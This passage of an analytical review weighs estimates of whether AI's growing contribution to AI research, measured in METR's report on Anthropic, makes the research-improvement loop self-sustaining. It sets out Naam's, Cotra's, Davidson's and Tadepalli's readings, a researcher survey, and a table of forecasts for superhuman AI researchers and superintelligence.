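The threshold depends on the return to research. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the range of returns implied by different estimates of efficiency growth.

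| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest return to research, 9 per cent per point would already be enough to sustain the loop. The conclusion that the loop falls short therefore depends as much on that return as on how much AI helps researchers.

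Cunningham and colleagues consider the response of capability the best measured of the three. The weak point of the estimate is its assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as more compute does. If many algorithms help only in larger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would gain less. If capability rose by 3 points per unit of logarithm instead of 6.5, each point would have to raise research effort by 33 per cent for the loop to sustain itself.

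A second way to estimate how research effort responds is to treat a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. This does not rely on asking staff how productive they feel. Older estimates of this trade-off suggest that one index point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers gives the rise in total research effort, provided the company divides its budget efficiently.

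At 30 per cent, the loop reaches the threshold when about half of the research budget goes to running AI researchers, but at 15 per cent it would fall just short even if the whole budget did. Companies have not published how much of their research budgets they spend this way. Cunningham and colleagues think the share was still low in September, but it must have been rising fast if other companies' use of AI coding grew at a rate similar to OpenAI's.

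They conclude that the loop was probably not self-sustaining but was getting stronger, and that it could become self-sustaining in the near future.

### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) draws on the same model but is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology.

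More cautious assumptions about how much AI helps researchers give a figure close to Naam's. If AI has made researchers 2.5 times as productive instead of four times, and labour counts for 55 per cent of research effort, each of the 16 points has added only about 3 per cent. The strength of the loop is then about 0.2. The difference between Naam's estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues is therefore no larger than the uncertainty in a single input.

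Naam also argues that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, and that progress has needed exponentially growing resources. Better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace as ideas get harder to find, so rising productivity need not bring faster progress.

He also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but METR's report in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled weakens that argument. A loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually raise the pace by only 11 to 25 per cent. METR's view that AI accounts for most of the doubling implies that AI sped up the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which would require a strength of about 0.4. Even Tadepalli's lower figure of 1.4 would require about 0.3.

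This comparison is rough because it assumes steady growth and attributes all of AI's contribution to the loop. Some of that contribution came from running many more AI agents, which takes chips as well as better models. Naam's estimate now looks too low, and he acknowledged that it might be, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. But METR's results don't show that the loop's strength exceeds 1.

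### Cotra's extrapolation

According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation of the acceleration at Anthropic implies superintelligence within a year. In round numbers, Anthropic made two years' worth of progress, at its old pace, in one year. Suppose, for example, that every further two years' worth doubles the pace again. The next three stretches then take six months, three months and six weeks, so six years' worth of progress fits into less than 11 months.

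Weaker compounding changes the result greatly. If each stretch makes research only 20 per cent faster, the next four take 10, 8.3, 6.9 and 5.8 months, or about two and a half years together. If new discoveries get harder exactly as fast as AI gets better, each stretch still takes 12 months.

Cotra's argument depends on several assumptions:

- METR is right that the pace has doubled and that AI is now the main cause.
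- Only research labour has grown faster than before, which is how she arrives at a roughly 10-fold gain in researchers' productivity.
- Better AI will continue to raise that figure, by more than enough to make up for harder discoveries.

Under the last assumption, a faster pace becomes an accelerating one. Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect researchers to keep getting faster. But by her own calculation, their productivity has to keep rising just to hold the pace at double, so productivity could rise every month without the pace increasing further.

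Cotra's extrapolation is conditional. Her headline claim begins with "if acceleration compounds", and she says the true productivity gain could be substantially more or less than 10-fold. She is more confident about the present. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra believes it already has. But the threshold requires only a doubled pace, which a loop with a strength of 0.5 can produce.

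### Davidson's three stages

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings made him much more confident that AI will soon automate all of AI research, because AI is better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. They made him only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, because that depends on how strong the loop is with compute held fixed.

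Davidson divides the loop into three stages.

**From capability to labour.** A moderate rise in index scores brought a large rise in quality-adjusted research labour. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to.

**From labour to total research effort.** More labour seems to have doubled the pace of progress before compute for experiments became a bottleneck. Davidson takes this as evidence against economists who expected scarce compute to cancel most of the benefit. Compute could still limit progress somewhat later, which he always found more plausible. Progress may also rely on algorithms that work only in ever larger training runs, although METR found no obvious obstacles, which is some evidence against that.

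**From research effort to capability.** Part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier rather than from extra effort, for example when reinforcement learning began to work well. Davidson takes this as a sign that returns to research are slightly higher than he had thought.

The first two stages together make up what Cunningham and colleagues call the response of research effort to capability, and the third stage combines their other two terms. Dividing the loop this way shows that people who doubt AI's contribution still have to explain the acceleration. Davidson points out that if AI labour did not cause it, something else made research more productive, which is evidence for higher returns.

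His second stage is the easiest to challenge, because he assumes that compute kept growing at the same rate. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also expanded its compute for experiments, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour alone could do, and a strong compute bottleneck remains possible.

Davidson concludes that progress after full automation "still could go either way". Even without a self-sustaining loop, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could handle that.

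### Where the readings differ

The largest disagreement is over how much more productive AI has made the researchers, with estimates ranging from 1.3-fold to 12-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests the high estimates by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. Greenblatt's formula implies that making every researcher seven times as fast is worth as much as having 11 times the compute. If AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers that much, the company should prefer losing 91 per cent of its compute for experiments, or 98 per cent of its researchers, to losing its best models, but Tadepalli doubts that its staff would agree.

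OpenAI has asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the best current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times for researchers and 1.10 to 1.12 times for progress as a whole. This question is better than asking people how many times as productive they feel, because they have to consider what they would lose. But the answers measure only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a useful research assistant.

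Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals' public models in late 2026, although many people believed its internal models were weaker. If internal AI were the main source of progress, its rivals should have pulled further ahead. Google DeepMind may have had better internal models than outsiders thought, so this is suggestive evidence at most.

Growth in computing for experiments matters almost as much. By the same formula, doubling the usual growth rate of Anthropic's research compute would alone make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast.

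Lifland and colleagues have come closest to repeating the September calibration with METR's results. They infer that each index point now multiplies research speed by more than earlier points did, and extrapolate that rise. If Anthropic staff's self-reports are accurate, they project that AI will become better than the best human researchers in December 2027. If all the speed-up came in the past 12 months, the date moves to July 2027. Their result supports the expectation that the response of research effort is growing, but the method only gives a date for automation and does not test whether the product of the three terms exceeds 1.

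One can partly update that test with two polls of Anthropic's staff, who reported a fourfold gain in March 2026 and about a 12-fold gain in October. A threefold rise would meet the 15 per cent threshold only if the company's models gained no more than about seven points between the polls. If they gained 15 points, the rise would be about 7 per cent per point. The comparison is inconclusive because the polls used different methods. A proper update would need the growth of algorithmic efficiency and research compute at Anthropic, but the company redacted its figures for algorithmic progress.

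### What AI researchers expect

Researchers disagreed about these questions before the latest measurements. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

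Twenty of the 25 people named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and then gradually takes over research. They agreed that recursive improvement is possible, but disagreed about what would happen once AI could do research independently. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

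The company researchers had seen more of what AI could do inside laboratories, but they may also have been more inclined to believe in the technology they had chosen to build. The sample was not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, including some they found through papers on intelligence explosions and others suggested by early participants. They also described an intelligence explosion to participants as "exponential growth" that eventually needs no human intervention. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so a participant could have expected an explosion in this sense without expecting self-sustaining acceleration.

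### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often refer to different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". This is a forecast of full automation, and it would come true even if the system took as long to build its successor as human researchers would.

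The same is true of Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets it. On that reading, AI could continue AI research without human help at least roughly as fast as with human labour.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project use two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The later milestone is AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat lower chance of reaching the first milestone.

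Other forecasts concern what comes after automation. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He also hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises how much they disagree.

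| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in a METR study | August 2025 | Training compute × efficiency grows three times as fast as before | 2029 | 20% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same study | August 2025 | The same | 2029 | 8% (median) |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | End of 2028 | 60% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Likely |
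| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Not far below 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
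| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expects it |

The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Erdil gives a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, even though his median date for full automation is 2040.

The step from the first milestone to the second relies on the transfer premise. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only AI research, so its results are no evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to superhuman AI in other fields. If someone expected a shortage of data in those fields to delay the second milestone, the speedup in Anthropic's research gives them no reason to change that view.

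### AI 2027 and events since

AI 2027, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in April 2025, describes month by month how a leading company automates its research and reaches superintelligence in late 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up in November 2026 is five months ahead of the scenario. If Tadepalli's figure of 1.4 is right, the lead is smaller.

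The scenario's authors did not foresee this. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4 per cent chance in the most aggressive forecast from their model. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. METR's assessment was the biggest reason they returned to a forecast of 2027. Such a large change after one assessment, with much of its evidence redacted, suggests that their dates could move again when more data arrive.

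In September, Naam compared the same scenario with measured progress and concluded that the real world looked nothing like it. Naam emphasised that real research is much harder than benchmark tasks, while Lifland and colleagues used estimates of the speed of progress at one company, Anthropic. AI 2027 has therefore done well so far on the pace of research there, but its most important prediction, that full automation leads to superintelligence within months, is about events that have not happened yet.
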